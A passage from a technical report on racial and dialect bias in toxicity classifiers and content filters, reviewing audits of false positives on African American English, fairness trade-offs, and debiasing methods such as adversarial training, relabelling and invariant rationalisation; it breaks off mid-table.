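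Dorn and colleagues' annotators marked 15.5% of the posts as harmful if written by a community member and 82.4% as harmful if written by an outsider. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for members and 0.60 for outsiders, far higher than in the study of three reclaimed slurs described at the start, where it never exceeded 0.21. One likely reason is that the annotators were given a detailed definition of harm. Under that definition, using a slur pejoratively counts as harmful only if the author is an outsider, so part of the gap between members and outsiders results from the definition itself.

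### Comparing the errors

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two widely used collections of tweets. The first, which Thomas Davidson and others published in 2017, has about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, by Antigoni-Maria Founta and others, has about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A tweet's African American English (AAE) score correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35). Its correlation with "hate speech" in the first collection was slightly negative (−0.06), so the association was mainly with milder labels.

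The classifiers then made different errors on the two dialects:

| Training data | Measure | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Davidson | Wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Wrongly classified as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Founta | Wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Wrongly classified as none | 4.2% | 30.5% |

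The first classifier's higher accuracy on AAE hid its false positives. It classified as offensive nearly half of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled that way. Its accuracy was high because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets in the collection as offensive, and the classifier usually gave those tweets the same label.

These error rates use the crowdworkers' labels, so if those labels are biased against AAE, the true false positive rate is higher still.

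The collections are also not typical of Twitter. The Davidson tweets came from a search for terms in a public list of hate speech vocabulary. When Sap and colleagues ran Perspective API on tweets in December 2018, its scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 in the Davidson collection but only 0.06 in a random sample from the Blodgett corpus. Even with a weak correlation, there can be a sizeable difference in how often tweets are flagged. On tweets by people who had reported their race, the average probability of "offensive" that the Davidson classifier assigned was 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors.

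An audit needs far more text to measure missed abuse than to measure false alarms, because abuse is rare. In the invented example at the start of this report, the classifier wrongly flagged 36 of 180 harmless AAE posts and missed 4 of 20 toxic ones. Both rates are 20%, but the plausible range is 15% to 26% for false alarms and 8% to 42% for missed abuse.

### Errors in both directions on reclaimed slurs

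Dorn and colleagues could measure both kinds of error against labels from the community. They tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective API and the open-source Detoxify, and three language models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral.

GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful posts written by members of the targeted group, but only 18% of the members' posts it flagged were harmful. Flags on outsiders' posts were usually right, but GPT-3.5 missed 36% of the harmful ones and the two toxicity classifiers missed more than half. A classifier that receives only the text must flag too many harmless posts by members or miss too many harmful posts by outsiders.

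Language models can take the author's identity into account if the prompt includes it. Adding the author's identity and four worked examples to the prompt raised LLaMA 2's precision on posts by community members from 0.19 to 0.40, but lowered its recall from 0.90 to 0.78. Precision was still poor, with three out of five flags wrong.

Precision was lowest, between 0.04 and 0.08 without added context, on 464 posts whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, for instance by saying "us". These figures make the classifiers look worse than they are, because apparently only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful (the recall values are all multiples of one fifteenth), so any imperfect classifier would have had low precision. The precision and recall values imply that GPT-3.5 flagged a little over half of the harmless posts and Perspective API nearly a fifth. The classifiers should wrongly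 flag a smaller share of ordinary posts, because Dorn and colleagues had chosen tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic.

### Could the difference lie in the content?

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) carried out a broader audit for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a simple classifier on each of five collections and ran it on tweets by users whose language the Blodgett model had scored as at least 80% Black-aligned or white-aligned. The table shows the share of tweets that received each of the main labels:

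| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016) | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Waseem (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
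| Golbeck (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta (2018) | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The ratio for sexism was still 2.0 for the Waseem (2016) tweets, even though feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled them. Unless the tweets really did differ in how much sexism they contained, the activists' knowledge of discrimination evidently did not mean they knew the dialect.

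The Black-aligned tweets may have contained more abuse. Nobody had labelled them, so the flag rates in the table cannot be read as error rates. Davidson and colleagues raise this objection themselves. The n-word occurred in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and the b-word in 1.7% and 0.5%. The Blodgett model may also use some of the same words to recognise AAE, in which case sorting tweets by dialect would partly sort them by words that the classifiers treat as abusive.

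To test this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the differences shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson (2017) classifier flagged practically all of those in both groups, marking 58% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 42% as offensive, compared with 65% and 35% of white-aligned tweets.

However, those two words do not explain most of the overall gap. The same classifier flagged 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, those tweets would contribute 3.95 points to the first figure and 0.65 to the second. The difference of 3.3 points is about a quarter of the gap.

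The rest could still come from other abusive language, but there would have to be a lot of it. The Founta classifier labeled 17.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 8.0% of the white-aligned tweets "abusive". If none of the white-aligned tweets were abusive, the false positive rate for them would be 8%. For the Black-aligned tweets to have the same rate, nearly 11% of them would have to be abusive, and the classifier would have to catch every one. Founta's team estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse.

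Whether 11% is absurd depends on how abuse is defined. Founta's definition covers rude language, especially profanity, and Dorn and colleagues cite a count in which one tweet in thirteen contained a swear word. Content could explain much of the difference if casual swearing counts as abuse, but almost certainly not if a tweet has to attack somebody. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect, and noted that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

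### Vocabulary, spelling and grammar

One way around the objection is to change a text's wording while keeping its content. Harris and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on the Davidson (2017) and Founta collections, and replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

| Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
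| Hate speech (Davidson) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech (Founta) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Vocabulary matters a great deal, but the first classifier still marked 64% of the reworded tweets as offensive, compared with 28% of the full set of 50,000 AAE tweets. Imperfect replacement of swear words may be part of the reason, since only 78% of the 50 reworded tweets checked had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning.

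To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues compiled lists of phrases typical of AAE, such as "he be" and "don't never", and looked at the tweets that contained them. The first classifier labelled 27.9% of tweets with features like habitual "be" as offensive, almost the same as the 28.5% for all the tweets. They conclude that the grammatical categories they studied had little effect.

That conclusion is weaker than the one about swearing. All the tweets were in AAE, so the study compared tweets that had a listed phrase with tweets that didn't, and the second group could still contain AAE grammar that the lists missed. Nobody rewrote the tweets in standard grammar to see whether the scores changed, a test Harris and colleagues recommend as a next step.

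Spelling alone can raise a sentence's toxicity score. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compare "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you", neither of which contains swearing. Perspective API scored the first at 0.04 and the second at 0.24. Detoxify scored them 0.03 and 0.76, and a version of Detoxify trained to be less biased scored them 0.02 and 0.53.

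Resende and colleagues tested these three tools and three others that measure whether a text is positive or negative (Vader, TextBlob and Flair). They used tweets, YouTube film reviews and two sets of spoken interviews. They counted the expressions in each text that appear in a dictionary of AAE and estimated how this count related to the score, controlling for parts of speech and types of vocabulary. They also compared texts with similar meanings. Most of the tools gave worse scores to texts with more AAE expressions, and the effect was stronger online than in the interviews. Vader and TextBlob, which use word lists and rules, were less biased in the paper's example sentences.

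An expression like "fuhgit" could raise a classifier's score because of its link with African American English (AAE) or because the spelling is unfamiliar. To separate these causes, an audit needs to include texts with spelling errors unrelated to dialect.

### A 2026 audit of image-generation filters

Kim, Choi and Kim included such a control in *Not Safe for All* (August 2026), an audit of the filters that screen requests to image generators. They had the language model GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into each of five other varieties. The table shows the results for three filters that judge the text of a prompt: the research models NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's Moderation API.

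| Filter | Prompts flagged | Standard | AAE | Chicano | Singaporean | Indian | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Harmless | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| NSFW-T | Harmful | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% | 74.1% | 69.4% | 73.2% |
| LatentGuard | Harmless | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| LatentGuard | Harmful | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
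| OpenAI Moderation | Harmful | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 28.5% | 29.8% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts about twice as often in AAE as in standard English, and nearly three times as often in Chicano English. The OpenAI filter hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but it missed more harmful ones in dialect. (Kim, Choi and Kim also describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful prompts, which is an odd complaint, since a filter ought to flag those.)

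As a control, they added random typos to the standard prompts until these were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by CLIP, a model that turns text into numbers. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so unfamiliar spelling in general does not explain its treatment of AAE and Chicano English.

The typing-error control suggests that dialect itself explains only part of the drop in detection. The OpenAI filter's detection rate fell by 4.6 points for Jamaican English, and typing errors alone lowered it by 2.8. For AAE, typing errors accounted for 1.2 points of the 3.1-point drop. Dialect speakers get weaker protection in either case, but a filter that handled unusual spelling of any kind would fix a good part of the problem. The filter also missed 70% of the harmful prompts in standard English, a much larger problem than any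 of the gaps.

Kim, Choi and Kim argue that the filters penalise marginalised dialects in particular, because Indian English made little difference. The results do not fully support this. NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts less often in Jamaican English than in standard English, and the harmful prompts in Indian English were so similar to the originals (0.97 out of 1) that there was little change for a filter to detect.

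The dialect versions are the study's main weakness, since no native speaker wrote or checked them. One translation into AAE turned "exhausted" into "tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word as well as changing the dialect. The researchers translated all the prompts back into standard English and found that their meaning and toxicity had barely changed, but this does not show whether anyone would write the dialect versions. Image prompts also differ from social media posts, so the percentages do not carry over to hate-speech detection, though a developer could apply the same method there with sentences written by speakers of the dialect.

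The problem also appeared in German and Arabic. The OpenAI filter caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. Its detection rate also fell from standard to Egyptian Arabic, but by less. It did not flag noticeably more harmless prompts in the regional variety of either language.

### Perspective API in its last weeks

Many of these audits tested Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for larger quotas in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun those audits. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published the API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets, so that researchers can still study its errors and compare new classifiers with it.

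Some of the older results were already impossible to reproduce, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version and found that about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 went the other way. The figures from 2018 are therefore evidence about the model as it was then. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation does not mention.

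The replacements have related problems. Detoxify was trained on data Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change between audits. An auditor should record the date, the threshold and, where possible, the exact version.

### Who bears the cost

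When a platform removes flagged posts, false positives will silence AAE speakers, and transgender and non-binary people who use reclaimed slurs, more often than other users. Dorn and colleagues mention that the algorithm behind the *New York Times* comment section rated tweets by drag queens as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. Being shut out of an online community can be a serious loss for people with little support where they live.

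The same groups can also get less protection from abuse. Text-only classifiers missed more than half of the posts that gender-queer annotators considered harmful when written by outsiders. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API tends to miss hate against marginalised groups, especially when it is implied. Harris and colleagues point to abuse within a community, such as attacks by Black users on Black women or Black LGBT people. If a classifier flags a large share of AAE posts, moderators will have trouble finding the real attacks among them.

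Toxicity classifiers can also do less visible harm when developers use them to filter training text for language models, discarding whatever is flagged. Google, DeepMind and Cohere have all reported doing this. If the classifier over-flags African American English, the new model is trained on less of it and becomes worse at understanding people who write it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training collections. It also notes that the banned-word list used to filter C4, a large collection of web text, removes a disproportionate amount of this language.

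Evaluation may not catch the damage, because researchers have often used Perspective API both to filter the training text and to grade the finished model. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a model that makes the same mistakes as Perspective then gets a good grade.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

Even with these measurements, an auditor has to decide what equal treatment means. One reasonable standard is equalised odds, which requires false positive and false negative rates to be the same for each group. Another is calibration, which requires scores to match the actual rate of toxicity in each group, so that 70% of posts scoring 0.7 are toxic. If one group's posts are toxic more often than the other's, an imperfect classifier generally cannot meet both standards.

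Suppose that 10% of the posts in one dialect and 20% of the posts in another are toxic. In both dialects, a classifier catches 80% of the toxic posts and flags 5% of the harmless ones, so it satisfies equalised odds. Among 1,000 posts in the first dialect, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 45, a precision of 64%. Among 1,000 in the second, it correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 40, a precision of 80%, so a flag is stronger evidence of toxicity there. To lower precision to 64% in the second dialect while still catching 80% of toxic posts, the developer would have to let the false positive rate rise from 5% to 11.25%.

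The same conflict affects the scores themselves. Let p be the share of a group's posts that are toxic, s₁ the average score of the toxic posts and s₀ the average score of the harmless ones. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal p:

p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p.

If error rates are equal at every threshold, s₁ and s₀ must be the same in both groups. The equation can then hold for two different values of p only if s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means the classifier never makes a mistake. Calibrated scores can happen to produce equal error rates at a single threshold, but precision will still differ.

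None of this matters if the two groups' posts are equally likely to be toxic. An auditor has to count the labels to check this, and label bias distorts the count.

In the invented example, 10% of the posts are toxic in both AAE and mainstream English, so the measures do not conflict. If the annotators also label 36 harmless AAE posts as toxic, the recorded share of toxic posts in AAE rises to 28%. AAE speakers then appear almost three times as abusive as mainstream English speakers, and a trade-off between the measures seems inevitable. A model calibrated to these labels will give AAE posts an average score of 0.28, when 0.10 would be correct.

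Equalised odds also gives a misleading result. If the classifier has to catch 80% of the posts labelled toxic and may flag 5% of the rest, it can do so by flagging about 29 of the 36 harmless posts mislabelled as toxic and 7 of the other 144 harmless posts. The audit would show a false positive rate of 5% for AAE, the same as for mainstream English, even though the classifier had flagged 20% of the harmless AAE posts.

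## Removing dialect signals: methods and their costs

A developer whose audit shows too many false positives on AAE can try to stop the classifier from using the dialect as a signal. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) trained a classifier on features meant to hide the dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) filtered the training tweets and, separately, corrected some of their labels. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) added a second classifier for AAE. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) used invariance training to choose which words the classifier could use.

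The table gives the four studies' main results as percentages. The overall score is accuracy for Xia et al. and Halevy et al., and F1 for the other two.

| Method | Study | Training tweets | AAE false positive rate, before → after | Overall score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Xia and colleagues | Founta | 20.9 → 17.7 | 81.2 → 80.3 |
| Adversarial training | Xia and colleagues | Davidson | 38.3 → 42.6 | 91.9 → 90.7 |
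| Training beside a dialect-only model | Zhou and colleagues | Founta | 16.8 → 16.1 | 92.3 → 92.3 |
| Keeping only "hard" tweets | Zhou and colleagues | Founta | 16.8 → 13.7 | 92.3 → 92.6 |
| Relabelling | Zhou and colleagues | Founta | 16.8 → 12.7 | 92.3 → 91.6 |
| Specialised AAE classifier | Halevy and colleagues | Founta | 22.9 → 18.3 | 94.3 → 94.3 |
| Specialised AAE classifier | Halevy and colleagues | Davidson | 30.8 → 26.2 | 96.5 → 96.4 |
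| Invariant rationalisation, dialect groups | Chuang and colleagues | Founta | 16.9 → 14.0 | 91.7 → 91.0 |
| Invariant rationalisation, word lists | Chuang and colleagues | Founta | 16.9 → 19.6 | 91.7 → 91.0 |

Most methods lowered the false positive rate by a few points and barely changed the overall score. Rows from different studies are not directly comparable because the researchers used different models, label categories and cutoffs for what counted as AAE. All the rates also depend on the original annotators' labels.

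### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Xia and colleagues used three networks. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts the toxicity label from those numbers, and an adversary predicts from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE. They first trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way. After that, training alternated between two steps:

1. Train the adversary to recognise AAE from the encoder's output.
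2. Train the encoder and classifier to minimise α × (error on the toxicity label) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%).

Setting α to 0.05 put most of the weight in the second step on hiding the dialect, but the adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 points. When training continued beyond six to eight epochs, the toxicity classifier's accuracy dropped sharply.

In the Founta test set, 71% of the AAE tweets had a toxic label, a far higher share than among other tweets. Any method that fully matches the distributions of the two groups would make the classifier flag the same share of each, so some of its predictions must disagree with the labels.

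The method failed on the Davidson tweets, where false positives on AAE rose. Xia and colleagues blame the test set, in which 97% of AAE tweets had a toxic label and only 49 did not. But the false positive rate also rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%, on 20,000 AAE tweets from the Blodgett corpus, which they assumed were all harmless. A shortage of test tweets cannot explain that increase. More likely, the training data contained too few harmless AAE tweets to learn from. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, likewise found that success depends heavily on how the developer builds the training set.

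Later classifiers also encode a lot of information about writing style. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier on Reddit comments and then tried to identify authors from its internal representations. With 25 candidate authors, they were right 40% of the time, compared with 8% for always guessing the most frequent author. The pretrained model did just as well before hate-speech training, so the information came from pretraining.

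Meisenbacher and colleagues also report that false positive rates varied between authors, with a standard deviation of 11 points around a mean of 8%. But the test set had only about six harmless comments per author, so chance alone would produce about that much spread.

### Filtering the data and correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues first trained two models together, one given only the tweet's estimated dialect and the other given the whole tweet. Because the dialect-only model already accounts for whatever the dialect predicts, the full model gains less by learning it too. They then discarded the dialect-only model. The method lowered false positives on AAE by less than a point.

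Filtering the training data worked better. The researchers recorded a classifier's confidence in each tweet's label during training, then kept a third of the tweets. Training on the "hard" third, where confidence stayed low, reduced the false positive rate by 3 percentage points. A harmless AAE tweet with a correct label is hard for a classifier that associates AAE with toxicity, so this third probably contained more examples that contradict the association. Training on the "easy" third, where confidence was high, raised the rate to 19.5%.

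The largest reduction came from changing labels. The assumption was that a tweet in AAE and its translation into white-aligned English should have the same label. Zhou and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. They gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training set.
2. A toxicity classifier judged each translation.
3. If a tweet had a toxic label but the classifier considered its translation harmless, they changed the label to harmless.
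4. They trained a new classifier on the revised labels.

The relabeling changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

They also compared how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had reported their race:

| Training data | White authors | Black authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
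| Original | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 points |
| Random third | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 points |
| "Hard" third | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 points |

Filtering for hard tweets hardly changed the difference between Black and white authors, although it had reduced false positives on AAE. Relabelling narrowed it by almost a third. (These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups write abuse equally often.)

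The relabelling had serious weaknesses, and Zhou and colleagues warn against using it in practice. Three of the four example translations delete the word "ass", and the fourth replaces the n-word with "bro", so the procedure changed vocabulary as well as dialect. The classifiers that labelled the translations were also trained on the original labels. One tweet telling somebody to take a day off kept its toxic label, apparently because the translation kept a swear word.

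The new classifier's F1 was 0.7 points lower on the same test labels. Some of that drop must come from cases where the classifier was right and the annotators were wrong, but the score does not show how many.

### A second classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues kept the dialect information and used it to choose which classifier makes the final decision. A general classifier first classifies every tweet. A second classifier then rechecks only the flagged tweets that the Blodgett model rates as at least 60% likely to be AAE, and either keeps or removes the flag. The researchers trained this second classifier further on unlabelled AAE tweets, then on the AAE tweets in the toxicity collections.

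The seemingly large reductions in the first table are based on very few tweets. The Founta test set contained 117 AAE tweets, of which about 17 were labeled harmless, so a drop from 22.9% to 18.3% is less than one tweet. The Davidson test set had even fewer harmless AAE tweets, about 13.

The specialised classifier also learned from the disputed labels. Halevy and colleagues found that annotators had marked 84% of AAE tweets in the Founta collection as toxic, compared with 26% of tweets in standard English. After the correction, the system still flagged AAE tweets 3.2 times as often.

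On a combined collection with labels for hate speech only, the false positive rate on AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the share of hateful AAE tweets that the system missed rose from 52% to 80%. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.3% to 94.2%.

The researchers read all 17 AAE tweets that the system got wrong in one run. It had missed ten tweets labelled toxic, five of which the researchers judged harmless. One of the others insulted Haitians with a homophobic slur and urged them to kill themselves. The system was meant to protect Black users from false accusations, but it let through this attack on Black people because the dialect model mistook the tweet for AAE and the specialised classifier then cancelled a correct flag.

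### Invariant rationalisation

The method of Chuang and colleagues is the closest of the four to IRM. It uses three models:

- A generator selects words from the tweet and masks the rest. The selected words are called the rationale.
- One predictor sees only the rationale and predicts the toxicity label.
- Another predictor sees the rationale and is also told which environment the tweet comes from.

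If the second predictor does better, the selected words must relate to the label differently in different environments. Training therefore pushes the generator towards words for which the extra information is no help. If Lᵢ is the loss of the predictor without the environment and Lₑ that of the predictor with it, the generator minimises

Lᵢ + R + λ · max(0, Lᵢ − Lₑ).

R encourages the generator to select about 20% of the words and keep them close together. The last term, the invariance penalty, has λ set to 10 and is zero when both predictors perform equally well. Ideally, a given rationale has the same probability of a toxic label in every environment, much as IRM requires.

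The first version used four dialect groups as environments: AAE, white-aligned English, Hispanic-aligned English and other. The second used word lists to divide the tweets into those with harmless mentions of a minority identity, slurs or similar terms, other swear words, or none of these.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Dialect groups | Word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all tweets | 91.7 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
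| F1, AAE | 95.9 | 93.1 | 95.0 |
| False positive rate, AAE | 16.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| F1, harmless identity mentions | 90.1 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| False positive rate, harmless identity mentions | 8.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| False positive rate, swear words | 63.4% | 57.9% | 61.1% |

A "harmless identity mention" here is an inoffensive word such as "Muslim" or "gay". The tweet around it may still be abusive.

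In one example from Chuang and colleagues, the ordinary classifier flagged a harmless tweet that contained "bullshit", while the new classifier let it pass after the generator masked that word. But the new classifier also passed a tweet in which the writer talked about beating an ex. Chuang and colleagues suggest that such errors involve mild toxicity, but that is a poor description of a threat of violence.

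### Losses that the averages hide

With dialect groups as environments, overall F1 fell by only 0.7 points, but it fell by 2.8 points on AAE and by 4.2 on tweets with harmless identity mentions. Only 602 of the 12,893 test tweets had such a mention, so even a large loss on them barely affects the overall score.

Chuang and colleagues do not report recall, but one can estimate it. If a share p of the tweets in a group have a toxic label, then

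recall = F1 × (p + (1 − p) × FPR) ÷ (p × (2 − F1)).

If 84% of AAE tweets are labeled toxic, as Halevy and colleagues found in the same collection, recall on AAE fell from about 95% to 89%. Any other share that fits the reported scores gives a drop of 5 to 7 points. Among 200 AAE tweets, the method would avoid about one false positive and miss about ten more tweets labeled toxic.

If annotators over-label AAE, some of those five tweets are harmless, although F1 counts all five as errors.

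The loss on tweets with identity mentions is harder to justify. Judging by a correlation that Zhou and colleagues report, a little under half of these tweets are labeled toxic. Recall would then have fallen from about 90% to 78%, so the classifier would miss more attacks on minorities. Chuang and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 to fluctuations in a small data set and problems with the labels. But the drop was several times the variation between runs, so chance differences in training are unlikely to explain it.

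For the invariant models, the researchers took all checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) with F1 within 3 points of the best on the development data and chose the one with the lowest false positive rate. They describe this procedure only for the invariant models, so some of the trade-off between false positives and recall may come from the selection rather than from invariance. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting both their ordinary and adversarial models for low false positive rates.

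The paper's table also lists F1 on AAE for the earlier methods of Zhou and colleagues, who did not report that score separately. The listed figures are their overall F1 scores. Comparing the 93.1 above with the 92.6 listed for "hard" tweets therefore does not show that invariance training did better on AAE.

### The choice of environments

Invariance training penalises whatever varies between environments, so how a developer divides the data largely determines what the model loses. When word lists defined the environments, the training did not single out dialect, and false positives on AAE rose, although three runs are too few to be sure by how much. The classifier may have compensated for the masked words by relying more on dialect. Deleting the listed words before training had a similar effect, raising the false-positive rate on AAE to 18.7%.

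A developer might instead treat each data set as an environment. Suppose the recorded label is x₁ + b·x₂ + noise, where x₁ measures real abuse, x₂ measures harmless dialect and b is the annotators' bias. As in the two-forum example, all variances are 1. If b is 0.5 in every data set, the bias is invariant, so IRM gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0.5. The model's error against the recorded labels is 1, the lowest possible, but its error against true toxicity is 1.25. Adding more data sets with the same bias would not reduce the error against true toxicity.

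If b were 0.4 in one data set and 0.6 in another, the IRM condition would remove x₂, even though both sets of annotators were biased in the same direction. Real collections do differ, so IRM might remove part of the bias. Halevy and colleagues found that 98% of AAE tweets and 80% of standard English tweets were labelled toxic in the Davidson collection, compared with 84% and 26% in the Founta collection and 50% and 24% in Golbeck's. But these differences also reflect how researchers found the tweets and defined toxicity, and the penalty would act just as strongly on a word whose meaning really changes between collections.

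Biased labels also cause trouble when the environments are dialect groups, the seemingly obvious choice for removing dialect bias. In the invented example from the background section, annotators might wrongly label 36 of the 180 harmless AAE posts as toxic and none of the 900 harmless mainstream posts. If the generator selects exactly the words that reveal real abuse, 20% of the AAE posts without such words have a toxic label, compared with none of the mainstream posts. A predictor that knows the dialect can use this difference to predict the labels, so the penalty counts against the correct selection.

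The generator can close the gap by also selecting a word that reveals the dialect. Both predictors can then identify the post as AAE, and both give it a 20% chance of being toxic, so the penalty disappears even though the bias remains.

In principle, selecting the entire tweet always satisfies the invariance condition in this experiment. Chuang and colleagues inferred each tweet's environment from its text, so a good enough predictor could do the same, and giving it the environment label would not improve its predictions. The limit on the number of selected words makes the environment harder to infer, but a single distinctive spelling may be enough.

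Invariant risk minimization (IRM) would work as intended if the bias differed between environments but the meaning of abuse did not. One environment could contain tweets labelled by crowdworkers, and the other tweets labelled by speakers of African American English (AAE) under the same definition of abuse. The dialect would then predict the label in the first environment but not in the second, so IRM would penalize the classifier for relying on it. But a developer with enough labels from AAE speakers could train on those alone.

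### Hiding the dialect or correcting the labels

The same invented posts show how hiding the dialect differs from correcting the labels. Suppose a classifier recognises real abuse perfectly and learns how often the remaining posts are labelled toxic.

| What the developer does | Predicted chance of toxicity, harmless AAE post | Predicted chance of toxicity, harmless mainstream post |
|---|---|---|
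| Nothing | 20% | 0% |
| Hides the dialect | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Corrects the labels | 0% | 0% |

Hiding the dialect spreads the 36 wrong labels over all 1,080 harmless posts. This works well here because mainstream posts with correct labels greatly outnumber the AAE posts. If there were equal numbers of each, the prediction for a harmless post would be 10%. The Davidson tweets had few correct labels to dilute the errors, because annotators had also labelled 80% of the standard English tweets as toxic.

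Because real classifiers have to work from words, bias can remain in the scores they give to spellings that occur almost only in African American English (AAE). Few mainstream posts contain those spellings, so the classifier has little data to correct the scores.

Correcting labels removes the error at its source and still lets the classifier use dialect where it is relevant, for instance in judging reclaimed slurs.

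This approach requires better labels, and the choice of annotators matters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Correcting only the labels that wrongly mark AAE as toxic, as the GPT-3 experiment did, would leave anti-Black language wrongly labeled as harmless. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators and having people write the translations.

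*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) applies the translation idea to language models. It reports that models associate tweets in AAE with negative traits and tweets in standard English with positive ones. Its method trains the model to give the AAE version of a tweet the same score it gave the standard English version. Prompting the model to avoid bias also helped in most cases, but the results varied between runs.

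In the same experiments, the models were more biased when given a tweet's dialect. Sap and colleagues found the opposite with human annotators, who rated AAE tweets as less offensive when they knew the dialect. The two results don't directly conflict, because the models were assigning traits rather than rating toxicity. Still, a developer should test whether naming the dialect helps before adding it to a moderation prompt.

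### Removing words across platforms

Deleting suspicious words from the training data is a simpler alternative. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) tested whether this makes hate-speech classifiers fairer and helps them perform better on unfamiliar platforms. They used posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

For each platform, they calculated how strongly each word or word fragment was associated with the label "hateful". They averaged these scores across platforms and had two annotators sort the top 200. Slurs, swear words and terms such as "kill" stayed in the text. The annotators divided the words they considered spurious into identity words, such as "Muslim" and "women", and other words, such as "people", "country" and "streets".

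The researchers then trained classifiers with each group of words either deleted or masked. Masking replaces every listed word with the same special symbol, so the classifier can still detect that a word was there. The table averages the results over all pairs of platforms. The false positive rate covers only posts that contain a listed identity word.

| Treatment of training text | Macro F1, same platform | FPR, same platform | Macro F1, other platforms | FPR, other platforms |
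|---|---|---|---|---|
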